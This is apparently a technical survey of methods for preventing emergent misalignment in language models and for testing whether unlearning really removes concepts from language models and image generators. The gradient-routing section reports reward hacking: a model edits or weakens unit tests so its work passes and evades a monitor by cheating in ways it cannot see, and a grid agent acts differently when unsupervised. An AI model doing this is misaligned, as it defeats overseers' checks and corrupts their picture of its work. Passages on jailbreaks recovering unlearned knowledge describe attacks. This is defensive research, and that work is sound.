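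Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the internal directions along which an unwanted disposition would develop. A researcher looks for candidate directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and selects those that seem related to the disposition. The method then projects them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. Later layers cannot use the missing directions, so strengthening them does not lower the loss, and training has to fit the data in some other way. After fine-tuning, the researcher switches the projection off.

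According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this made emergent misalignment about ten times rarer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, the two models in the original tests. The main drawback is the preparation, because each model needs its own autoencoder and a person to interpret the features.

Persona vectors are cheaper to prepare. A persona vector is the direction of a character trait, such as being evil. Researchers prompt the model to answer questions once as an evil assistant and once as a helpful one, and compute

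e = average activation (evil) − average activation (helpful).

Subtracting the persona vector e while a model runs suppresses the trait. To prevent the trait from developing, researchers instead add the vector during fine-tuning, so that each activation h becomes h + αe. The model then no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Suppose fitting the data takes a shift of 5 units along e. If the added vector supplies those 5 units, the weights don't have to change to produce the shift, and the trait is gone once the researcher removes the vector. Concept ablation, by contrast, makes the direction useless for fitting the data.

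*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B. Each dataset below contained subtly harmful answers. The first three columns of figures show how often the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the last two show how often it gave them to questions on the dataset's subject. A good defence should lower the first rate and, in this test, leave the second unchanged.

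| Dataset | Unrelated, no defence | Unrelated, persona vector | Unrelated, mixed data | Same subject, no defence | Same subject, persona vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Law | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Persona vectors reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6 percent on average, and computing one took less than a GPU-hour. But on three of the four datasets they also kept the model from learning much of what the dataset taught. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers, ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66 to 91 percent, but training with a strong persona vector lowered it to 38 percent.

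Kaczér and colleagues prefer the defence in the "mixed data" column. It mixes in 5 percent ordinary conversations, chosen because an aligned model predicts them much better than misaligned models do. This preserved what the model learned from all four datasets. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that diluting harmful data with ordinary data can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. The model then behaves well on standard questions but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

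Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, choose the directions by a causal test. They compare a model before and after it becomes misaligned, and look for sparse-autoencoder features that changed. They keep a feature only if strengthening the change makes the original model misbehave and reversing it improves the misaligned one. Fine-tuning then minimises the usual loss plus

λ Σ max(0, z − z_original)²,

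where z is the activation of a selected feature. (For features that weaken as the model becomes misaligned, the difference has the opposite sign.) The penalty is zero as long as a feature is no more active than in the original model. The model can therefore go on using the feature as it did before, perhaps to recognise malice in other people's writing.

With 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent across six subjects and lowered performance on the fine-tuning tasks by about 4 percent. It balanced the two better than persona vectors did. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. A new search found other features at the same layer that could also cause misalignment, so the model had probably learned to use directions the penalty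 did not cover.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found their features using bad financial advice, but blocking those features also worked for subjects such as law and medicine. Directions do not always transfer this well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a direction found with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, while removing the model's own direction helped.

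### Confining a disposition to an adapter

Gradient routing can also confine dispositions. Its tolerance of missing labels matters even more here, because a model can learn to misbehave where nobody is checking. In an early experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid towards a diamond and away from a ghost. The reward distinguished between the two only when the agent was under supervision, which the agent could observe. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost under supervision and approach it otherwise. Gradient routing put the two behaviours in separate modules, and the agent performed well using only the diamond module, even when just 5 percent of the squares were under supervision.

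In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues extend this to language models. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that required both a solution and the program that tests it, so the model could cheat by changing the test. A monitor detected only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes.

When the cheating the monitor caught was penalised, the model learned to cheat in another way, by deleting a rule from the test, in about 26 percent of its answers. Ward and colleagues instead added two small adapters. Answers the monitor flagged could change only the first, while all other answers could change both. They also trained the second adapter alone on programming problems that offered no opportunity to cheat. The monitor never affected the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it.

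With both adapters in place, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of its answers. After Ward and colleagues deleted the first adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they repeated the training without routing and deleted the same adapter, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of its answers.

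## Testing what the model does after unlearning

Developers should test a model before unlearning a concept as well as after. A low score afterwards means little if the original model never knew the concept, so the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends first checking that the concept is present.

### A test plan

The table lists tests for an image generator meant to have unlearned Van Gogh's style or a language model meant to have unlearned the Harry Potter books.

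| Test | Example | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt or question | "Which school does Harry Potter attend?" | The method failed outright |
| Rewording or translation | The same question in Russian | The model lost only the wording used in training |
| Description without the name | "A harbour by the painter of *The Starry Night*" | The edit blocks a name and leaves the concept |
| The same fact in open and multiple-choice form | "Name Harry's owl", then four names to choose from | The model no longer writes the answer but can still pick it out |
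| Longer request about the subject | "Describe a day at Hogwarts" | The model writes gibberish |
| Permitted use | "Summarise this passage about Hogwarts" | The edit removed abilities that should have survived |

Few evaluations cover the whole list. *FAME* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, points out that earlier benchmarks for language models used only English. For image generators, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) translates 1,000 prompts per concept and counts how often the concept appears. Rewording within English can also matter. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, cite an experiment in which simple paraphrasing raised an unlearned model's scores tenfold. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models often incorrectly answered the questions used for unlearning, but made far fewer mistakes on reworded questions about the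 same claims.

### Scores and averages

Target accuracy is the share of prompts for which the removed concept still appears, or the share of questions about it that the model still answers correctly. Unlearning accuracy is the share of outputs in which a detector no longer finds the concept, so for pictures it is usually 100 percent minus target accuracy. Retained accuracy is measured like target accuracy, but on concepts that the model should keep. *CE-SDWV* (2025) splits it into in-domain and cross-domain accuracy. When one style is removed, the other styles count as in-domain and objects as cross-domain.

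Attack success rate measures how often attempts to bring the concept back succeed. An attempt is usually an adversarial prompt, which a person or program has found by searching for prompts that make the model produce the concept. But *HyperErase* (2026) computes an "attack success rate" from plain prompts such as "an image of a" followed by the object, both for the target and for the nine objects the model should keep. In that paper, a low rate is good for the target but bad for the other nine objects.

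Averages can hide the failure that matters most. In this invented example, the figures are the shares of pictures that still show a removed style:

| Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in English | 0% | 12% |
| Reworded | 2% | 15% |
| Described without the name | 6% | 14% |
| Translated | 52% | 19% |
| Average | 15% | 15% |

Model A would pass a test in English and fail for anyone who writes in another language. Model B leaks a little everywhere.

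A perfect removal score can also come from a broken model. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), switching off one term of the method cut the attack success rate from 12.7 percent to zero, but it also raised FID from 15 to 91 and lowered the CLIP score from 29 to 16. The generator no longer drew the concept because it could no longer follow most prompts.

Saha and colleagues try to prevent such results from looking good by combining removal and picture quality in one score:

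a = 1 − (attack success rate)/100, b = 1/(1 + log(1 + FID)), score = 2ab/(a + b).

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. With natural logarithms, the complete method above scores 0.41 and the broken generator 0.31. A version of the same method that left the attack success rate at 74 percent and picture quality intact scores 0.27, below the broken generator. This happens because the logarithm reduces a sixfold rise in FID to a fall in b from 0.27 to 0.18, so a developer still has to look at the two parts separately.

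### Form dependence

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how much forgetting depends on the form of a question. They made language models unlearn 200 famous people and asked about the same facts in four forms: a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model must spell out character by character. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell on Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model. The last column covers people the model should still know.

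| Method | Direct | Gap | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Direct, people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% | 33% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| Concept redirection | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% | 3% |

The first two methods train on questions and refusals. They work best on direct questions, hardly affect multiple choice, and make the model refuse questions about other people too. Gradient ascent and NPO train on running text, so they work about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions. They are weaker on multiple choice, because training lowers the probability of the token "1947" after text about Stephen King's birth but not the probability of "A", which is the right answer if option A is 1947.

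Concept redirection, Ye and colleagues' own method, edits one MLP layer so that the activation for "Stephen King" becomes the activation for someone else, such as Donald Trump. It did best in every column, although it reduced the multiple-choice probability by only a quarter. The edited model answers fluently with facts about the wrong person, which is a drawback in any product people consult for facts.

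The retain column is needed to tell whether the results in the other columns show successful unlearning. On Mistral 7B, NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 80 percent for the people to be forgotten, but also by 72 percent for the people to be kept.

No question format is always the hardest to suppress. In the study of scientific claims, true-or-false questions showed the most forgetting, while multiple-choice and fill-in-the-gap questions showed the least. The editing experiments with PISCES and EMBER also gave different results for open and four-option questions.

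A tester can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, or of the full text of each answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, put an optimised adversarial string before WMDP biosecurity questions. The unlearned model got 53.9 percent right when scored by letter, but 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer itself. In another test, they searched for short additions to a prompt that draw out the right answer. Compared with the original model, right answers were slightly harder to draw out after NPO when the model only had to choose an option, but tended to be easier to draw out when it had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend publishing a table of leakage across formats, because changing the format can reverse the ranking of two methods.

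### Harmful and permitted uses of one concept

Most benchmarks test forgetting and retention on unrelated questions. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, August 2026) tests both on the same concept. Its 2,583 pairs of texts cover 68 concepts with both harmful and harmless uses, such as encryption, disinformation and chemical synthesis. For cybersecurity, one text might help someone steal user data and the other might explain how to protect it.

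Kale and Harris first fine-tuned each model on both halves of every pair, then applied unlearning methods to the harmful half. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful questions and the helpfulness of answers to harmless ones, each from 0 to 1. Separation is helpfulness minus harmfulness. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
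|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL, which lowers the probability of forgotten tokens | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse harmful questions | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

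Gradient ascent made the model less helpful than the original, though it looks safe from the first column alone. RMU did best of the four unlearning methods, with half the separation of the model that was never trained on the harmful texts. RMU did better on larger models, reaching 0.53 on Qwen2.5-32B.

Training a model to refuse also beat every unlearning method. The comparison is uneven because the refusal-trained model started from the original weights and had never learned the harmful answers. A refusal also does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. Results varied by concept. Three of the four methods separated uses of automation especially well in a small Qwen model, but all four did especially badly on that concept in Llama.

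Separation can also mislead when reported alone, because a model that is harmless and useless scores about zero, and so does one that is equally harmful and helpful. The benchmark also has limits. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model might tell them apart by style. Kale and Harris also generated the test questions from the training answers and left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism.

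### When the detector or judge is wrong

Every count of remaining concepts depends on whatever decides that the concept is there. Suppose a detector recognises a style in a share s of the pictures that have it, and wrongly reports it in a share f of those that don't. If p is the true share of pictures with the style, the detector will report

m = ps + (1 − p)f, so that p = (m − f)/(s − f).

Xiahou and colleagues' classifier caught only 42 percent of one-step Van Gogh pictures before any unlearning. If it never gave false alarms, a reported 8 percent after unlearning would mean that about 19 percent of the pictures still had the style. The true share could be higher, because faint traces of a style are probably harder to detect.

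*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* calls the lack of a reliable style detector a major challenge. It used CLIP scores instead of human raters, which it describes as slow, expensive and easily biased. According to *EGLOCE* (2026), however, CLIP captures what a picture shows but largely misses local texture such as brushstrokes. *EGLOCE* used ChatGPT as a judge, and *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used GPT-5. Both also report LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look but can't distinguish a lost style from a changed subject.

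Testers should check the detector before relying on it. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a detector that chooses among 1,119 artists, and first confirmed that it was over 99 percent accurate on the artists to be erased. Even so, a detector that must name one artist can make unlearning look more successful than it is. If unlearning moves a picture slightly from Van Gogh towards one of his imitators, the label changes, though a viewer might still recognise Van Gogh's style.

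Automatic scoring of text can also be wrong. ROUGE, a common score, counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model can score well by repeating the question's wording while getting the fact wrong. Language-model judges avoid this problem, but their ratings depend on their instructions. Kale and Harris compared their judge with two human annotators, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.72 after they replaced the examples in the judge's instructions with explicit criteria. Under those criteria, the judge rates incomprehensible answers as harmless. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but it means that a model can pass even if it no longer produces comprehensible answers.

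### Agents that search for failures

A fixed list of prompts covers only the failures its writer thought of. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) introduces STACE, in which several language-model agents devise tests for an image generator. One agent uses summaries of published research to propose a test for the erased concept. A second criticises the proposal, and a third writes the code to run it. A detector then checks the pictures, and a summary of the results goes into the next round.

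Xue and colleagues mainly tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing ten concepts with ESD, one at a time. STACE and five other automated methods each produced 100 pictures per concept, with STACE working in ten rounds of ten. The table shows how often the erased concept appeared.

| Erased concept | STACE | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 90% | 57% |
| Andy Warhol | 40% | 30% |
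| Pablo Picasso | 25% | 14% |
| Mickey Mouse | 20% | 11% |
| Superman | 17% | 12% |
| Bird | 92% | 92% |
| Airplane | 80% | 95% |
| Dog | 60% | 90% |
| Nudity | 67% | 84% |
| Violence | 20% | 69% |

STACE averaged 51.1 percent. The paper gives 45.9 percent for the strongest rival, but that method's ten published scores average 48.9, so STACE's overall lead is about two points. Its main advantage was on styles and cartoon or comic-book characters, where most other methods found little. When GPT-5 wrote a list of prompts in one go, the average was 12.6 percent. A developer relying on that list would have concluded that Van Gogh, Picasso, Mickey Mouse and Superman were completely erased.

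When training with ESD increased from 200 to 500 epochs, the share of STACE's tests that exposed at least one failure fell from 68 to 39 percent, partly because fewer tests ran successfully (71 percent, down from 92). Among other erasure methods, the share ranged from 34 percent for MACE to 68 percent for SPM, which uses a small adapter.

These shares are sensitive to false alarms because a test counts as a failure if even one of its ten pictures is flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of clean pictures, a perfectly erased model would fail 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of its tests. The image-level figures in the table are therefore safer, though someone still has to judge ambiguous pictures, such as whether a man in a red cape counts as Superman.

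### Comparing behaviour with changes in the weights

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) adds a measure of internal change to the usual tests. For each weight, it computes

F = average of (slope of the prediction loss with respect to that weight)²

over a set of texts, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight. The internal change is the length of the difference between the old and new lists of F values, divided by the length of the old list. Ataee and Triantafillou compute it separately for text on the target, text on related subjects, and general text.

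The comparison covered 12 methods on four models. The table shows results for five of them, meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy columns give the relative drop on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Internal change, target | Internal change, related | Internal change, general | Accuracy drop, target | Accuracy drop, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
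| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

ATU barely changed the model. Of the 12 methods, only RMU made a substantial change that was larger on the target than on related subjects, and the difference was slight. Gradient ascent changed the model most on general text, so its low score on the target reflects a damaged model. NPO and DPO look selective by accuracy but changed the model more on related subjects than on the target. Across all 12 methods, the internal and accuracy-based measures of selectivity were almost uncorrelated (−0.13).

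Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge two possible explanations for the disagreement. Either the questions missed some damage, or the internal change did no harm. Their fluency check favours the first explanation for NPO. The NPO model's perplexity on text about related subjects rose by a factor of about 10³⁰, so it would almost never write such text, yet its accuracy on related questions fell by only 16 percent. Four-option questions are a poor test of whether a model can still discuss a subject.

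The internal measure can't show whether knowledge is gone, because rerouting or suppressing it also changes the slopes. A small change may mean that the method failed or that the forget set needed little change, as with TOFU's invented authors. The same method can also leave different patterns in different models. RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B, but on Zephyr-7B it affected related subjects at least as much as the target.

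### Do benchmarks overstate progress?

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, argue that many benchmarks share properties that make weak methods look good, such as a clean separation between the forget and retain sets. Scores can change sharply when a tester makes small, non-adversarial changes to the questions, such as making them depend on both sets. According to *FAME*, BLUR's designers, who built a benchmark with overlapping sets, similarly consider earlier assessments too optimistic because real requests rarely separate so neatly. Thaker and colleagues add that they do not want to discredit any one benchmark, and that a comprehensive one would be extremely hard to build.

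Feng and colleagues reply that tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is, by teaching the model the answers. They estimate that 55 percent accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits of information, and that an adversarial string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500. To show that a string can help a model that has not unlearned anything, they trained a small model until it had memorised the WMDP biosecurity questions, then used it to optimise a string on seven of them. Placing this string before every question raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The experiment shows that the risk is real, but not that earlier attacks worked this way, because those attackers had no model that had memorised the test. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers publish how much information an attack could have added and keep it below a fixed limit.

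Dorna and colleagues responded to the criticism by testing how reliable the scores are. They trained 30 models on facts about some of TOFU's invented authors and 30 similar models without those facts, then checked how well each of 12 scores separated the two groups. They also checked whether each score stayed reliable when they stored the weights less precisely or trained the model further. Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text a model must be given to complete the rest exactly, was the most reliable overall. It separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for ROUGE. Most versions of membership inference attacks also separated the groups well, but they did poorly when the models were changed.

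Even when a forgetting score is reliable, the highest value is not necessarily the right target. In the same study, a model retrained without the facts scored 0.31 on a combined measure of forgetting, while a method that pairs gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.97. Ranking by forgetting alone would put that method first, although its model behaved very differently from one that had never seen the facts. When Dorna and colleagues combined forgetting with privacy and general usefulness, the method came last of eight. They warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

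## Testing whether the concept is still inside the network

Researchers test whether unlearning removed a concept or only suppressed it by reading the model's activations, comparing its weights before and after unlearning, adding the concept's features back in, or training the model a little further. These tests can mislead, often because the tester supplies part of the concept.

### A silent output

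Samanta and colleagues studied the problem in an autoencoder small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 inputs into four numbers, then reconstructs the inputs. Each input represents a feature that is absent 90% of the time and otherwise has a value between 0.2 and 1. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions in the compressed space.

After ordinary training, the researchers penalised any output for B while keeping the encoder, the compressing half of the network, fixed. B's output fell almost to zero, and its average AUROC for detecting B was 0.505 over 100 networks, where 0.5 is chance. They then restored one number, the bias of B's output unit, to its value before suppression, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. In a similar group of 30 networks, the average before suppression was 0.853.

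When B appears alone with size m, its output unit computes

z = qm + b

and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here b is the bias, and q is how strongly B drives its own output. Suppose q is 0.5 and suppression has lowered b to −0.6. A large B (m = 1) gives z = −0.1, a small one (m = 0.2) gives −0.5, and no B gives −0.6. The output is zero in all three cases, but the values underneath are still in the right order. Raising b to −0.05 turns the outputs into 0.45, 0.05 and 0.

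The restored output caught only 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B, at a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. Perfect recovery is impossible because A and B cancel each other. For example, A alone at size 0.3 produces the same compressed activation as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3.

A rise in B's output does not by itself show recovery, so Samanta and colleagues also tested inputs without B. These negative controls exposed a false recovery that tests using only inputs containing B would have missed. Replacing z with its absolute value also makes the silent output active again. In the example above, however, A alone at size 1 gives z = −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1, so the altered output is 1.1, compared with 0.1 for B alone. B's output is now strongest when only A is present. Across mixed inputs, this change gave an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than chance, and an empty input produced an average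 output of 0.766.

Restoring the bias no longer worked when the encoder trained at the same rate as the rest during suppression. The AUROC was then 0.501, about chance. The length of B's contribution to the compressed activation had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023, so little was left to recover by restoring the bias.

In a follow-up, Samanta and colleagues removed the penalty on B and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution shrank almost as much, to 0.0025. When they also kept B out of the inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2. B interferes with the reconstruction of the other features without helping it, so training on those features alone weakens B. This may benefit methods that keep training on a retain set, but only if the same happens in large models, where concepts are rarely independent.

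### What probes can establish

The concept was still detectable after its feature had been shrunk. A linear probe of the compressed activations scored 0.511, close to chance, but a probe built from decision trees scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. The signal the linear probe missed was weak and fragile, since adding noise a tenth as large as the original activations lowered the tree probe's score to 0.502. A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier could not detect the concept on the inputs tested.

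Probes also read activations, while a language model's knowledge is in its weights. Deeb and Roger point out that probes score poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though jailbreaks still extract the knowledge. The probes score poorly because RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text. Jailbreaks probably work by changing the prompt enough to avoid the scrambling.

A successful probe also needs a baseline, because a network that never saw a class may still represent it well enough for a new classifier to recognise it. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore compares unlearned image classifiers with ten networks trained from scratch without one CIFAR-10 class. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two networks' representations of the same pictures differ only in rotation and scale.

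For pictures of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained networks scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearning methods scored outside that range, including several whose accuracy on the class was zero. One of them, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), scored 0.60, barely more than the original network's 0.58. Another, Amnesiac, scored 0.09.

According to the paper, a score outside the range shows that the network differs from retrained ones, but a score inside it doesn't prove that the class is gone. A low score doesn't prove that the class is still stored, either. For example, Amnesiac's score is so far below the original network's that the method may have scrambled the activations for that class.

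### Checking stored concept vectors

Someone with the weights can check directly whether unlearning changed the places where a model stores a concept. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called ConceptVectors. It uses the stored vectors in MLP layers, which PISCES also edits.

LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B, two open language models, each have 352,256 of these vectors. As with the features in PISCES, the model's output matrix shows which tokens a vector promotes, and the top tokens often share a theme. For Harry Potter, they include fragments such as "Hog" and "Herm". Hong and colleagues discarded 30 percent of the vectors with an automatic filter, had GPT-4 rate how clear the theme of each remaining vector was, and checked the highest-rated ones by hand.

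They then tested whether the model uses each vector by adding random noise to it and asking the model questions about the vector's concept and five others. A vector passed only if answers about its concept changed a lot and the other answers stayed similar. About a fifth of the candidates in LLaMA and a quarter in OLMo failed, which left 285 vectors.

The next table shows results for LLaMA. The first two columns compare each concept vector before and after unlearning, by cosine similarity and by the overlap of its top 200 tokens (the number shared, divided by the number that appear in at least one list). The last two columns give the overlap in wording (ROUGE) between the unlearned model's answers and the original model's. The version of MEMIT shown trains towards uncertain answers. Needle damages only the concept vector.

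| Method | Cosine | Top-token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.347 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.392 | 0.471 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.410 | 0.459 |
| MEMIT | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.159 | 0.539 |
| Needle | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.672 | 0.973 |

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU greatly changed the answers but barely changed the vectors. An overlap of 0.988 means about 199 of the 200 top tokens stayed the same. These methods also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much as answers about the target.

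Needle was bound to do well on the first two scores, because it edits the same vector that the benchmark checks. Its effect on the answers is more informative. Damaging that one vector, out of 352,256, clearly changed answers about the concept and barely changed other answers, so the vector matters. But the answers about the concept still shared much of their wording with the original ones, which suggests that much of the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

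An unchanged vector could be harmless if unlearning had permanently stopped the model from activating it. Hong and colleagues tested this on ten concepts. The vectors' average activation on questions about their concepts was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO. Under one automated jailbreak it rose to 2.92, so the unlearned model could still use the vectors. Questions in a language with little training data lowered the activation to 0.81, possibly because the model uses other vectors for that language.

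Hong and colleagues consider changing these vectors necessary for removal but don't claim it is sufficient. The benchmark covers only concepts with a clear vector of their own. It also ignores the attention layers, which can store facts too, so a model could pass and still retain the concept.

### Giving an image generator part of the concept

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three painting styles. Their tests give the edited model some help and check whether the concept returns:

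- searching for a new word embedding that makes the model reproduce pictures of the concept
- letting the original model do the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model the rest
- adding extra noise at every step, so that the picture can stray from its usual course

The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept and, in the last column, how often it found other concepts when the prompt asked for them. RECE repeatedly searches for embeddings that bring the concept back and edits the weights to counter them. STEREO fine-tunes the model against adversarial prompts. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

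| Method | Ordinary prompt | New embedding | Original's first 5 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
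| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with an ordinary prompt, but the other tests split them into two groups. UCE, both versions of ESD and RECE seem mainly to steer the model away from the concept. The other three methods made the concept less likely, but also did more damage to other concepts. The division isn't perfect, because STEREO is in the second group and the concept still returned in 21.2 percent of its pictures when the original model did the first ten steps.

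These results are weaker evidence of stored knowledge if the test itself supplied information about the concept. Researchers originally developed the embedding search to teach a generator new things from a few pictures, so some of the recovery may be new learning. After five steps by the original model, the picture may already contain a rough outline of a church. Lu and colleagues also asked the models to fill in a masked part of a picture, and the classifier found the concept in 62 to 69 percent of pictures for every method. But the classifier's input included the unmasked part, so a model with no knowledge of the concept might also have scored well.

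The noise test is the cleanest of these tests because it adds no information about the concept. It made edited models generate a church again in cases where both the embedding search and an adversarial prompt had failed. The researchers ran it several times per prompt and kept the image that best matched the concept, so some successes may be luck. Running the test on a generator trained without the concept would show how often luck produces a match, but they compared the edited models only with the original.

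Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, include a control for lucky hits. Their audit uses pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat or a dog. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's activations then shows how each feature's activation differs between the two prompts. The score for a feature is

A(1 − R),

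where A is how large and consistent this difference is in the original model, and R is the share of it that survives erasure. A high score means that the feature responded clearly to cats before the edit and hardly does so now.

While the edited model generates an image, the audit changes its activations on a few dozen top features. To each feature, it adds the original model's activation for cats minus its activation for dogs. The prompt, weights and starting noise stay the same, and the test scenes differ from those used to find the features. As a control, the audit adds the same values to other features chosen at random. The table shows how often a detector found the concept.

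| Concept | Original model | After ESD-x | After ESD-u | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% |

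With random features, no figure in these rows exceeded 6 percent, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce cats. Recovery was generally weaker after ESD-u, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the embedding search recovered less after ESD-u than after ESD-x or UCE.

A positive result shows that the edited model can still turn the right internal signal into a cat, but not that it can produce that signal by itself, because the signal came from the original model. The zeros for Monet mean only that these features, at the strengths tried, did not bring the style back. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing layers in the audit and report the one with the better test result. Some pictures the detector accepted contained only parts of the concept or its texture.

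### Relearning some facts and testing others

If the training data in a relearning test contain the answers, the model may score well because it has just learned them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by splitting the unlearned facts into two sets, T and V, then training on T and testing on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing all of T does not help with V.

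Their definition of removal uses questions nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer and U(θ) are the weights after unlearning, removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

meaning that the weights contain no information about the answer. Had the true year been 1949, the unlearned weights would not have been predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, but if training on T raises accuracy on V, and T itself reveals nothing about V, the information must have been in the weights.

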